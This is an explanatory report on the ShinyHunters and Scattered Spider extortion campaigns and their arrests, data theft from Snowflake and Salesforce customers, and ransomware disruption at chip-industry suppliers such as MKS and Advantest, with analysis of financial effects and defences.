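Dutch police had already arrested a suspected senior member, Pepijn van der Stap, on 15 September. KrebsOnSecurity's *Dutch Police Arrest ‘Reformed’ Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation* (2026) reports that he had left prison in December 2025 after serving a sentence for data theft and extortion, and was working for a Dutch security company. ShinyHunters denied that he was involved with the group. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Rey took control of the ShinyHunters name after the arrest and boasted publicly about the FBI theft.

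Jordan confirmed on 3 October that it had arrested a suspected member. Reuters identified him as Rey, and its sources said he was helping the FBI find the others. When he was arrested, the group was trying to extort money over data from Jeppesen ForeFlight, an aviation software company that Boeing sold in 2025. The company said the incident had not affected its operations or products.

On 8 October, as part of the investigation, the FBI arrested Edward Dubrovsky, an executive at a Canadian company that victims pay to negotiate with extortionists. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to extort money by threatening to expose information and with interfering with commerce by threats, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Arrests Executive at Ransomware Negotiation Firm* (2026). The complaint is under seal, and no court has yet ruled on the charges.

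KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say van der Stap exchanged frequent messages with Dubrovsky and with at least one executive at a large US consulting firm. The sources also say the negotiators often knew of new victims before the victims did. Investigators suspect an executive at a US firm helped run a ShinyHunters extortion website that listed nearly 100 organisations. Prosecutors had not charged that person by 19 October. If the accusations are true, some victims may have told the extortionists' associates how much they could afford to pay.

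### What the arrests changed

US courts have sentenced all five defendants in the text-message phishing case. Noah Urban, from Florida, received ten years in August 2025. Buchanan pleaded guilty in April 2026 to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft, and received six years in November. In Britain, Jubair and Flowers pleaded guilty in June 2026, on the day their trial was due to start, and the judge gave each five and a half years. Jubair's lawyer said criminals had groomed him from a young age, but the judge found no ringleader behind the attack and thought the pair had acted mainly out of "selfish bravado".

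Attacks under the same names continued after most of the earlier arrests:

| Police action | What followed | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024: British police arrest Flowers | Spring 2025: attacks on Marks & Spencer and Co-op | Geo News; HeadTopics |
| June 2025: French police arrest four suspected ShinyHunters members | October 2025: a new leak site names 39 organisations | Sophos; Brady |
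| October 2025: the FBI seizes BreachForums' web addresses | January 2026: the alliance phones employees at new targets | Brady; KrebsOnSecurity |
| 15 September 2026: Dutch police arrest van der Stap | 22 September 2026: ShinyHunters claims the FBI breach | KrebsOnSecurity; Cybernews |
| September–October 2026: Jordan detains Rey, and the FBI arrests Dubrovsky | 16 October 2026: the extortion website goes offline | The National; KrebsOnSecurity |

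This sequence shows that the remaining members could carry on without the people who had been caught, though the arrests may still have prevented some attacks. Criminals also replaced lost infrastructure quickly. After US authorities seized BreachForums' web addresses in May 2024, the forum was back within two weeks.

Police action seems to work better against a particular crew than against a name like Scattered Spider. The conspiracy Buchanan admitted to ended in April 2023, the month Scottish police searched his home at the FBI's request. But he wasn't arrested until June 2024, and he was sentenced more than three and a half years after the search. Other young offenders had plenty of time to take up the same methods before they saw anyone punished for them.

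Some offenders keep trying to hack after they are arrested or convicted. Jubair was evidently the 17-year-old whom the London jury convicted alongside Arion Kurtaj over the Lapsus$ attacks. He was about eight months into an 18-month youth rehabilitation order when he attacked TfL. Prosecutors said Flowers tried after his arrest to reach websites linked to the Crown Prosecution Service and to the prison that held him. City of London Police want courts to be able to restrict convicted hackers' use of technology after their release.

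Britain's National Crime Agency says it has "severely disrupted" the threat from Scattered Spider, according to UKNIP's *Teen hackers who crippled TfL in £29m cyber attack jailed*. Former members can work under another name, so the best test of that claim would be whether break-ins using the same methods become rarer, but nobody has a full count of those.

The arrests of autumn 2026 may do more damage to ShinyHunters than earlier ones. Dutch police arrested van der Stap while he was logged in to the messaging app Signal, so they could read his recent conversations. Rey is reportedly taking investigators through his own devices and messages. Investigators could use both men's messages to identify the freelancers who supply the group with stolen credentials. But if Sekoia is right that separate clusters share the ShinyHunters name, some of them may have had little contact with either man.

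## Data theft from Snowflake and Salesforce customers

Between 2024 and 2026, ShinyHunters and other extortion crews stole data from hundreds of companies, often without entering the companies' own networks. They took it from online services where the companies kept their records, mainly Snowflake, which stores and analyses large datasets, and Salesforce, which tracks customers, sales and support requests.

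### Why one platform exposes many companies

A platform like Salesforce gives each customer its own account, and an intruder in one account can't see into the next. But the accounts all have the same login system and export tools, and usually the same names for the tables that hold contacts and support requests. Thieves who have learned to steal the data in one account can therefore repeat the steps at hundreds of companies. They also avoid the security software on each company's network, because they can reach the platform over the internet.

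Suppliers whose software connects to many customers' accounts add to the risk, because a thief who breaks into one supplier may get access to all of those accounts.

| Campaign | How the thieves got in | Who could have closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, 2024 | Stolen passwords for accounts without MFA | The customers, and Snowflake by requiring MFA |
| Salesforce phone calls, from October 2024 | Employees approved a malicious application | The customers, and Salesforce through stricter default settings |
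| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Access tokens stolen from a supplier | Mainly Salesloft |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Text-message phishing at a supplier | Mixpanel |
| Single sign-on calls, January 2026 | Employees entered logins and MFA codes on fake pages | The employers |
| Canvas, April–May 2026 | Flaws in the platform itself | Instructure, which makes Canvas |

### Old passwords at Snowflake

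In 2024, thieves stole data from Snowflake's customers by logging in with real passwords. Mandiant traced every case it handled to stolen customer credentials, most of them from infostealer malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that the malware had infected computers Snowflake did not own. The thieves probably compiled their logins from several collections of infostealer data, and they targeted accounts without MFA, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*.

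Some of the passwords were several years old. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks* dates the first sign of the campaign to 14 April 2024. Mandiant began investigating data from an unidentified database five days later, but only identified several Snowflake customers as victims on 14 May. Each victim sees only its own loss, so a campaign like this can continue for weeks before anyone notices what the victims have in common.

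Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 customers that they were potentially exposed, so the thieves may not have taken data from all of them. Those notified included the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster, both named in Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*.

The customers had left MFA off and kept using old passwords. Snowflake allowed both, and its default setting was partly to blame, since so many customers made the same mistake. A year earlier, the Cyber Safety Review Board had urged technology companies to build stronger logins into their products by default. In June 2024 Snowflake said it was developing a plan to require MFA.

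### AT&T's reported payment and the prosecutions

AT&T, the US phone company, disclosed in July 2024 that thieves had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers, covering about six months of 2022. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, but not what people said or wrote. Wired reported that AT&T had paid a hacker about $373,000 in bitcoin in May and received a video that supposedly showed him deleting the data. AT&T did not publicly confirm this, but a cryptocurrency-tracing company told Wired that a transfer of about that size had occurred.

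If the report is right, AT&T paid far less than the $5.7 million median for the largest companies in Sophos's survey. In November 2024 someone calling themselves Kiberphant0m posted what they claimed were AT&T call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. If the logs were genuine and came from the same theft, AT&T's payment did not get every copy of the stolen data deleted.

A US indictment unsealed in November 2024 charged Connor Moucka, from Ontario, Canada, and John Binns, an American living in Turkey, over the Snowflake thefts. It accuses them of extorting at least 36 bitcoin, then worth about $2.5 million, from at least three victims. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* similarly puts the gains at more than $2 million. Most of the 165 customers therefore probably paid nothing, though some may have paid without telling the police.

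Cameron Wagenius, a US soldier who used the name Kiberphant0m, pleaded guilty in 2025 to unlawfully transferring confidential phone records. Later that year he admitted conspiring to hack and extort phone companies. Prosecutors had told the court that his first case and the case against Moucka and Binns arose from the same intrusions.

### How a connected application bypasses the login

The Salesforce thieves tricked employees over the phone, so they didn't need to find old passwords. From October 2024, they phoned companies' call centres posing as IT support, according to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025). They claimed there were connection problems and said they needed the employee's help to close a support ticket. Some asked for passwords and MFA codes, and others persuaded the employee to connect an application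 to the company's Salesforce account.

Companies often connect outside applications to Salesforce, for example to copy new sales leads into it automatically. An application can't answer an MFA prompt each time it needs data, so Salesforce gives it an access token, a digital credential that takes the place of a login. The process works as follows:

1. An employee logs in to Salesforce as usual, with a password and MFA.
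2. The employee approves the application. In the phone campaign, the caller directed the employee to Salesforce's real setup page and had them enter a code that linked the attackers' application to the company's account.
3. Salesforce issues a token to the application, which can now read whatever data the approval covers.
4. The application sends the token with each request for data. Salesforce checks that the token is valid and doesn't ask for a password or a second factor.
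5. The token works until it expires or someone revokes it. The application may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without involving the employee.

The FBI warned that this method gets around MFA, password resets and login monitoring. Because Salesforce issued the token, the thieves' requests can look like those of a trusted application. Even a hardware key doesn't help, because the employee is on the real website and approves the wrong application.

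The attackers often used a modified version of Data Loader, Salesforce's program for importing and exporting large amounts of data. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) reports that they sometimes named it "My Ticket Portal" to fit the caller's story. Their skill varied. One attacker copied the data in small portions and had taken only about 10% when the victim noticed and cut off access. Another ran small tests, then quickly copied entire tables.

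Some victims received no demand until months after the theft. The extortionists then phoned or emailed employees, said they were ShinyHunters, and demanded bitcoin within 72 hours. Google suggested that the thieves might have passed the data to a partner who specialised in extortion. That would fit ShinyHunters' later statement that it handled extortion for other thieves.

### Google among the victims

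Google's researchers published their warning about the calls on 4 June 2025. In August, the company disclosed that attackers had used similar methods in June to copy data from one of its own Salesforce accounts. The account held contact details and notes for small and medium-sized businesses. Google said it cut off the thieves' access after a short time, and that they took basic information, most of it already public.

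Google is a leading AI developer, but the theft had little to do with its models. The theft of customer profiles from Cisco in July 2025 happened in much the same way, though Cisco did not name the company that ran the database.

In every case Google saw, the attackers manipulated employees and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Google recommended that companies let only a few trusted administrators approve applications, which prevents attackers from talking call-centre employees into approving malicious ones. It also recommended keeping a list of permitted applications and restricting the internet addresses from which applications can connect.

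Salesforce could have helped by making such limits the default sooner. In September 2025 it began blocking most users from connecting applications that their company's administrators had not installed. By then, the attackers had been making these calls for almost a year.

### Tokens stolen from Salesloft

In August 2025 thieves stole tokens from Salesloft, without phoning anyone at the companies they used the tokens to rob. Salesloft's AI chatbot, Drift, talks to visitors on companies' websites and passes sales leads to Salesforce. Drift's customers had approved its connection to Salesforce, and Drift held a valid token for each customer. Salesloft later said that an intruder had been in its account on the code-hosting service GitHub between March and June, and had then reached the cloud systems where Drift's tokens were stored.

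The thieves used the tokens at least from 8 to 18 August. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI*, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, which shut the thieves out of every customer's Salesforce account at once.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. After copying the data, they searched it for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake. Such credentials end up in a sales database because customers and support staff paste them into support requests. The thieves tried to hide their activity by deleting records of their queries, but the main logs survived.

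The investigators first thought the theft affected only connections to Salesforce. On 28 August they reported that the thieves had also used a Drift email token to read messages in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's office software. They advised customers to treat every token they had given Drift as stolen.

Several victims sell security products. Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks confirmed that business contact details and information from support cases were stolen, according to RH-ISAC's *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments*. Cloudflare, which had stopped the 2022 phishing campaign with hardware keys, also had support cases stolen. It searched the stolen text, found 104 tokens for its own services and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

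Nobody had tricked these companies' employees, and more secure logins would not have protected the companies. They could still have limited how a stolen token could be used. Okta reported that someone tried to use a stolen token to access its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted the connection only from approved internet addresses.

It is unclear whether the people who made the phone calls also stole the Drift tokens. Google and the FBI track the callers as UNC6040 and the token thieves as a separate group, UNC6395. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters said in October that it would soon extort hundreds of Drift's customers, but it could have obtained the data from someone else.

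### The demand on Salesforce

Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters opened its leak site on 3 October 2025. The site named 39 organisations, including Toyota, FedEx, UPS and Disney, according to Krebs on Security (2025). For each organisation, it listed the amount of data stolen and the date of the theft, with dates from May to September.

The group also offered to drop its demands on all the customers if Salesforce paid. This would have saved the group dozens of separate negotiations, and it evidently hoped that Salesforce would pay to keep its customers' trust.

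The size of the demand is uncertain. Unit 42's *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* describes the notice as demanding $989.45 million for about one billion records. The two numbers are so close that 989.45 million may have been the number of records. A ransom of that size would also have been far larger than any the group is known to have received.

Salesforce told customers that it would not "engage, negotiate with, or pay any extortion demand". It had good reason to refuse, since paying would have shown other criminals that they could steal data from a platform's customers and get the platform to pay.

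The FBI seized the leak site's public web address by 9 October, the day before the deadline, but Unit 42 reports that the site's dark-web version stayed online. After the deadline, the group published files from only a handful of the 39 organisations, including the airline Qantas. It may have been bluffing about some of the others, or some may have paid privately.

### The single sign-on calls of January 2026

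In January 2026 the callers targeted single sign-on logins, which open many applications at once. They posed as IT staff and told employees that the company was updating its MFA settings, according to Mandiant findings quoted by KrebsOnSecurity. Employees then entered their passwords and MFA codes on a website with the company's branding. The attackers used these to log in and register their own MFA device.

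From there they copied files and internal messages from the victim's cloud applications, as SecureLogix's *Vishing for Access* describes. A thief with a single sign-on account can try every application the employee uses, while one with a Salesforce token is limited to what one application can read. At an AI company, the employee's applications might include code repositories and research documents.

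Unlike the malicious applications, this method fails against a hardware key or passkey, because the employee logs in on a fake page and the key will not sign for it. Employers who still relied on codes remained vulnerable more than three years after the attacks on Twilio and Cloudflare had shown that hardware keys stop this kind of phishing and codes do not.

Google tracked the activity under three names, so several teams may have been involved. Some victims reportedly paid, perhaps as much to stop the harassment of their executives as to protect the data. Nobody has published the amounts. Many victims first learned of the theft when the group named them on Telegram.

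### The Canvas breach

The attack on Canvas in spring 2026 is the clearest case of the platform itself being at fault. Canvas's maker, Instructure, let teachers open free accounts without checking that they worked for a school. The thieves exploited a flaw in how these accounts handled support tickets, according to The Hacker News' *Instructure reaches ransom agreement* (2026). Schools could not have prevented the theft, because the flaw was in Instructure's software.

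Instructure detected the intrusion on 29 April and disclosed it on 1 May. By 6 May it was telling customers that Canvas was safe to use (Tech Times, *Instructure Pays ShinyHunters Ransom to Protect 275 Million Canvas Users' Private Data*, 2026). The next day the attackers used a second flaw to post their demand on the login pages of about 330 institutions. Instructure took Canvas offline while many colleges were holding final exams, and it permanently closed the free accounts.

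ShinyHunters claimed to have 3.65 terabytes of data, including billions of private messages. Instructure has confirmed the kinds of data taken but not the group's figure of 275 million people. Higher Ed Dive's *Canvas owner reaches ‘agreement’ with threat actors after data breach* lists usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment details and messages. Instructure said the thieves did not get coursework or credentials. TechInformed reports that the company found no evidence of further theft on 7 May.

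The damage seems to have stayed within Canvas. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which assesses the cost of cyberattacks, counted about 160 affected British universities and colleges, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector After Canvas Data Breach*. The centre found no evidence that the attackers had moved from Canvas into the institutions' other systems.

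### Whether Instructure paid

On 11 May Instructure announced an agreement with the attackers. It said they had returned the data, provided logs as proof that they had destroyed their copies, and promised not to extort any of its customers. It did not say whether it had paid, as the Associated Press noted in OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data stolen* (2026). News reports differ on this point:

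| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Instructure made an agreement with the attackers | Confirmed by Instructure |
| Instructure paid a ransom | Reported as fact by The Record and Computer Weekly, but not confirmed in Instructure's announcement |
| The ransom was $10 million | Mentioned as a report by Cybernews, unconfirmed |
| The attackers deleted the data | Claimed by ShinyHunters; Instructure concedes that it can't be certain |

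The Record's *Instructure pays ransom after Canvas incident as Congress announces investigation* treats Instructure's announcement as confirmation that it paid. That goes further than Instructure's words, but a payment is very likely, since the attackers had little reason to give up the data for free. A ShinyHunters representative told Reuters that the data was "deleted, gone" but would not discuss the terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Canvas’ Parent Company Reaches Agreement With Hacking Group Behind Breach* (2026). The logs are weak proof of deletion because they can't rule out a copy stored elsewhere.

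Michael Klein, who had worked on school cybersecurity at the US Department of Education, told Higher Ed Dive that the data did not seem dangerous enough to justify a ransom. He would make an exception for attacks that could cause physical harm, such as one on a hospital.

Instructure accepted a deal much like the one Salesforce had refused, with a single agreement covering all of the platform's customers. It was in a weaker position than Salesforce, which could say that its platform had no flaw, because Instructure's platform had two. Schools had also begun to contact the attackers themselves, and the agreement meant they did not have to negotiate individually.

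### OpenAI and Mixpanel

In November 2025, an attacker stole data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, a company that records how people use websites. OpenAI used Mixpanel on the site where developers manage their access to its models. Mixpanel discovered on 9 November that the attacker had exported a dataset after a phishing campaign by text message. It gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI published a notice the next day.

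According to the notice, the data could include developers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It did not include ChatGPT conversations, passwords, payment details, the requests that developers' software had sent to the models, or the API keys that such software uses to access them. OpenAI said the attacker had not entered its own systems, and the company stopped using Mixpanel.

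The main danger from this theft is further phishing. A criminal who knows that someone has an OpenAI developer account can send a convincing fake warning about the account to try to steal an API key. With a working key, the criminal could use OpenAI's models at the developer's expense, but could not copy the models' weights.

### What such thefts reach

Sales databases and website analytics mostly contain information about customers. Google and OpenAI lost this kind of information in these thefts, and neither reported losing code or model weights. AI developers have no reason to keep weights in such services, because the files are very large and belong in the storage systems attached to the computers that run the models.

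Support tickets can be more sensitive, because customers describe their problems in detail and attach files. In September 2025, attackers stole images of government identity documents from the chat service Discord through a customer-service supplier. Users had submitted the images to appeal against decisions about their age. An AI company's tickets could contain confidential prompts or documents that a customer sent to explain a fault.

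Consultants' files carry a similar risk. In autumn 2025 a group called Crimson Collective stole files from a server used by consultants at Red Hat, which makes software for large companies, and then used the Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters leak site to extort the company. The thieves claimed the files included clients' passwords, tokens and network details. Red Hat confirmed that the server held project specifications, sample code and internal messages about its consulting work, but did not confirm that it held working credentials.

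Credentials contained in the stolen data are the most plausible route from these thefts to an AI developer's models. Suppose an engineer at an AI company pastes a cloud access key into a supplier's support ticket, and thieves later copy the ticket. If the key still works and has broad permissions, they could use it to get into the company's storage without a password or MFA. The Drift thieves were searching for this kind of key. An AI developer can reduce the danger by limiting each key to one task and replacing keys often, so that a key in an old ticket gives little or no access.

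## Ransomware that halted chip equipment and chip production

Ransomware can stop production altogether, whereas the thefts from Snowflake and Salesforce customers left most victims able to keep working. In the chip industry, one supplier's stoppage can also delay its customers. That seems to have happened in February 2023, when attackers hit MKS Instruments, a US company whose parts go into chipmaking machines.

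### What stopped at MKS

Chipmakers build chips in layers on silicon wafers by repeatedly depositing thin films and etching parts of them away. Much of this happens in vacuum chambers. MKS Instruments makes parts that control conditions inside the chambers, such as pressure gauges, gas valves and power supplies, as well as lasers and optics for other steps. Its *Annual Report 2022* lists revenue of $3.5 billion for that year, 58% of it from the semiconductor market. MKS also says it can "address over 85%" of the market for wafer-processing equipment, which refers to the range of equipment it makes parts for, not its market share.

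MKS discovered the ransomware on 3 February 2023. Three days later, it told investors that the attack had affected business systems, "including production-related systems", and that it had suspended work at some sites to contain the damage, according to the filings reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2023-02-06 MKS INC Cybersecurity Incident* (2023). On 13 February, it said that its vacuum and photonics divisions, two of the company's three, were having serious trouble processing orders, shipping products and servicing customers' equipment.

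The third division, which sells chemicals and plating equipment, was unaffected. MKS did not explain why. It had acquired that business, Atotech, less than six months earlier, and its annual report still listed combining the two companies' computer systems as a risk. If the networks were still largely separate, that could have kept the ransomware out of Atotech.

The exact length of the stoppage is unclear. On 28 February, 25 days after the discovery, MKS's chief executive said the company had begun to restart the affected operations and expected to restore them "over the coming weeks", Cybersecurity Dive reported. By 3 May MKS had restored its operations worldwide. Some sites were therefore probably down for more than three weeks, and full recovery may have taken up to three months.

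### How a factory stops when its machines still work

Ransomware can halt a factory without reaching its production machines. Staff rely on ordinary business software to see which orders to fill, find parts in the warehouse and prepare shipping documents. A chip factory also needs software that tracks each batch of wafers and sends the machines their settings for the next step. Operators can't safely continue without it, even if the machines still work.

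Victims also shut down systems themselves, because until investigators know how far an intruder has got, any connected computer could be infected or help the ransomware spread. MKS suspended some sites as part of its defence, so the attackers may have encrypted much less than the company switched off. A company that keeps its factory network separate from its office network can switch off less, though it still needs a way to receive orders and ship goods.

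### Sales lost and sales postponed

MKS had expected revenue of about $1 billion in the first quarter of 2023. On 28 February it warned that the attack would reduce this by at least $200 million, but said it would recover the vast majority of those sales by the end of June. Its share price rose about 5% after the call, according to *MKS optimistic on $200M ransomware recovery* (2023), from the trade site Optics.org.

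MKS Instruments eventually reported revenue of $794 million, about $206 million below its original expectation (MKS Instruments, 2023). On its results call, the company attributed about $160 million of the shortfall to the ransomware and the rest to weaker demand late in the quarter (MKS Instruments, 2023). The drop from the previous quarter's $1,085 million greatly overstates the effect of the attack, because chipmakers were already cutting their spending on equipment.

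Most of the $160 million in sales was probably delayed rather than lost. A customer whose machine needs a particular MKS part may have to wait for it, and MKS increased production once its factories were running again. In May it said it was on track to recover most of the revenue by the end of June, and it forecast second-quarter sales of $980 million, plus or minus $50 million. If that forecast included the full $160 million, the rest of the business would bring in only about $820 million, so a good second quarter would not have meant that demand was strong.

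MKS put the direct costs of the incident at $7 million in the first quarter, after recoveries. These were mainly for forensic experts, lawyers, stronger security and work to restore its systems and "access our data". The list doesn't mention a ransom, but its wording is too vague to rule one out.

The $160 million in delayed sales, spread over the eight weeks between the attack and the end of the quarter, comes to nearly $3 million a day. The median demand on the largest companies in Sophos's 2026 survey was $5.7 million, or about two days of delayed sales. This comparison, which an attacker could use to argue that paying is cheap, overstates the benefit of paying. A victim that expects to make most of the sales later loses much less than $3 million a day, and buying a key doesn't restart a factory immediately, because staff still have to decrypt and check the systems.

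### How the delay reached Applied Materials

Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chipmaking machines, buys parts from MKS. On 16 February, Applied Materials (2023) forecast sales of about $6.4 billion for its second fiscal quarter (February to April). It said this forecast included an estimated $250 million reduction because of "a cybersecurity event recently announced by one of our suppliers".

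Applied did not name the supplier or respond when The Record asked whether it was MKS. BNN Bloomberg's *Applied Materials Sales Shortfall Linked to Cyberattack at MKS* identified the supplier as MKS because MKS had announced a ransomware attack the same month. This is very likely right, because MKS's annual report lists Applied as one of its two largest customers, and Applied's chief executive described the supplier as a major one whose disruption would affect shipments.

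The $250 million is larger than the entire $160 million revenue shortfall that MKS attributed to the attack. A missing part can hold up a machine that costs many times as much. Applied and its competitor Lam Research together accounted for about 24% of MKS's revenue in 2022. Even if Applied had accounted for all of that, its proportionate share of the shortfall would have been only about $38 million. The true share may have been higher, because MKS's sales to the chip industry fell more sharply than its other sales, but it was probably still far below $250 million.

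Applied also expected to recover the revenue later. Applied Materials (2023) then reported quarterly sales of about $6.63 billion, near the top of its forecast range. It may have received the parts sooner than it feared, or other sales may have made up for the delay. The $250 million is a forecast of disruption, and Applied's total sales don't show how much of it occurred. Adding it to MKS's $160 million would not give a valid industry total, because the price of an Applied machine already includes the MKS parts inside it.

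### Why chip production is exposed

MKS has competitors for most of its products, and its annual report names several makers of power supplies, pressure gauges and gas controls. But a competitor's product is little help during a stoppage of a few weeks, because machine makers design their equipment around particular parts and chipmakers are reluctant to accept a substitute until they have tested its effect on their chips. MKS itself depends on some suppliers that are the only source of a component.

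Customers can cover a short interruption at a supplier with parts they have in stock. MKS received and shipped a large portion of its orders within 90 days, and customers used to quick deliveries may keep few spares. Holding more would make a ransomware attack on a supplier less disruptive, but it would tie up money in parts that may become obsolete.

Old computers are another weakness. Chipmaking machines are expensive and can stay in use for decades, so the computers that control them may run software that no longer receives security updates. Replacing a computer could mean retesting the whole machine. Factories can isolate the computers from the rest of the network, but engineers still need a way to load settings and collect data. Neither MKS nor Advantest, a later victim, said that ransomware had infected such computers.

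A chip factory is also harder to restart than a plant that assembles parts. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months, and a long wait between certain steps can ruin it. After a shutdown, engineers have to stabilize and check the machines before resuming production. A factory that normally runs day and night has little spare capacity to make up for lost time. A stoppage at a chip factory is therefore more likely to cause permanent losses than one at MKS, which could work through its delayed orders.

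### Microchip and Advantest

In August 2024, ransomware hit Microchip Technology, an Arizona-based company with its own chip factories. It mainly makes chips for embedded systems (small computers built into other products) and industrial controllers. The company reported that it noticed suspicious activity on 17 August and concluded two days later that an intruder had disrupted some of its servers and business operations (Microchip Technology, 2024). It isolated the affected systems and shut others down.

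SC World's *Microchip Technology's production affected by ransomware attack* noted that Microchip gave no date for a return to full capacity. Microchip described factories that had slowed rather than stopped, so the company may have avoided the worst of the restart problem.

Advantest, a Japanese company, makes machines that test chips, including AI chips, before they go into finished products. It detected unusual activity on 15 February 2026. Four days later, Advantest (2026) said that an intruder appeared to have entered parts of its network and deployed ransomware. Like MKS and Microchip, it took some systems offline as a precaution.

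| Attack | What the company confirmed about production |
|---|---|
| MKS, February 2023 | Work suspended at some sites; two of three divisions had serious trouble with orders, shipments and service |
| Microchip, August 2024 | Some factories running below normal levels; trouble fulfilling orders |
| Advantest, February 2026 | Production, shipments and customer support continued |

Advantest suffered much less damage. In March, its *IT System Incident Update* (2026) reported that the company expected no material effect on its results for the financial year. Advantest credited its containment measures and contingency plans, but acknowledged that taking systems offline might cause difficulties for customers and suppliers. It did not disclose how the intruder got in or which systems the ransomware hit, so it is hard to tell how much of the outcome was due to good preparation and how much to luck.

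The data theft took much longer to become public. In March, Advantest was still investigating what the attackers might have taken, and its outside experts had seen no sign that anyone had published its data. In October 2026, nearly eight months after the attack, the company began telling people that the attackers had stolen their personal information, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack*. 三村 (2026) reported in *アドバンテスト、2月のランサムウェアによるサイバー攻撃で個人情報漏洩の恐れ* that the stolen data may include US Social Security numbers, passport numbers, and medical and financial details.

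### Whether the attacks delayed AI chips

Neither MKS in its first-quarter results nor Advantest in its statements mentioned a delay to AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. Of the three attacks, the one on Advantest was the most closely linked to these chips, but the company kept shipping its testers. Microchip's main products have little to do with accelerators, although servers also contain small controllers.

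The attack on MKS could have affected the supply of accelerators indirectly. *MKS optimistic on $200M ransomware recovery* cites a Bloomberg report that MKS also supplies TSMC, which makes many of the leading AI chips, as well as Intel, Samsung and the lithography company ASML. But late delivery of new machines mainly delays a chipmaker's expansion, because its existing machines keep working unless they need a repair or a spare part that the supplier can't provide. Any effect on accelerators would therefore probably have appeared months later, when it would have been hard to separate from changes in demand.

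The damage was also limited because chipmakers were buying less equipment in early 2023 and could more easily tolerate a delay of a few weeks. The same stoppage would do more harm when chipmakers were short of machines and had already promised customers the chips those machines would make.

### Counting attacks on manufacturers

Published counts usually cover manufacturing as a whole, so they give only a rough idea of the threat to chip and electronics makers. The industrial security company Dragos found that 119 ransomware groups had hit more than 3,300 industrial organisations in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Japanese chip-testing toolmaker Advantest suffers ransomware attack* (2026). More than two-thirds of the victims, or at least 2,200, were manufacturers. Sophos used leak sites to count 99 groups that targeted manufacturers in 2025, of which Akira, Qilin and Play were the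 most prominent.

*Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that MM Research Institute, a market research company, counted 80 data leaks from cyberattacks on Japanese manufacturers between January and September 2026, up from 52 in the same period of 2025. Ransomware and attacks on servers at overseas offices and group companies were especially common. Across all industries, leaks at businesses with 300 or fewer employees nearly doubled to 195, which matters to large chipmakers because many of their suppliers are small. The survey counts only data leaks, so it would not include an attack that stopped a factory without exposing data.

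Leak sites show whom criminals claim to have robbed, but not whether production stopped. Some of the claims are false or recycled, and a group may leave out a victim that pays quickly. No group had claimed the attack on Advantest when Infosecurity Magazine published *Leading Semiconductor Supplier Advantest Hit by Ransomware Attack* in late February 2026, so a count from leak sites that week would have missed it. Such counts also give a small workshop the same weight as MKS, even though a stoppage at MKS can delay machines worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

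## Files stolen from TSMC, its suppliers and other hardware makers

Criminals also steal files from hardware makers without stopping their factories. How much they can earn depends on who wants the files: the company that lost them, a customer whose documents it held, a rival manufacturer or a fraudster. Criminals asked for $70 million after one theft of data connected with TSMC and about $200,000 after another, although the files in the $70 million case seem to have been less sensitive.

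### The $70 million demand over Kinmax's files

On 28 June 2023 a LockBit affiliate known as Bassterlord said on Twitter that TSMC had been hacked, Security Affairs reported. LockBit then listed TSMC on its leak site and demanded $70 million. Researchers at vx-underground, a site that tracks cybercrime, attributed the attack to a LockBit subgroup called National Hazard Agency, according to The Record. The group gave TSMC seven days to respond, then extended the deadline to 6 August (Tom's Hardware, *Hackers Claim $70 Million Ransomware Attack on TSMC, Hits Supplier Instead*).

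The attackers had actually broken into Kinmax, a Taiwanese company that supplies and sets up computer systems for TSMC. Kinmax discovered on 29 June that someone had entered a test environment where it prepared systems for customers. In its statement in Neowin, Kinmax said the thieves took settings such as installation configuration files. TSMC said it had lost no customer data, and it stopped exchanging data with Kinmax.

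ITPro's *TSMC faces $70 million LockBit ransom demand following hardware supplier breach* reports that the attackers also claimed to have entry points to TSMC's network and employees' login details, and threatened to publish them. The leak site had no samples to support this, although Bassterlord had posted screenshots. TSMC told the Taipei Times (2023) that it usually checks and adjusts hardware, including its security settings, before installing it. If TSMC did so here, Kinmax's default settings would have revealed little about the finished systems.

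### The sale of TSMC's employee records

On 8 November 2026 someone offered 6.9 gigabytes of TSMC employee data on a criminal forum for 3 bitcoin, or about $200,000. The seller claimed to have 46,000 records, posted 499 of them as a sample and threatened to leak everything if nobody bought the data by 15 November, according to TechRadar's *TSMC confirms cyberattack and data breach*. Each sample record reportedly had 19 fields. 聯合新聞網's *4.6萬筆員工個資驚傳外洩！台積電證實 但強調系統未見入侵證據* lists national ID numbers, home addresses, bank details and emergency contacts among the leaked information.

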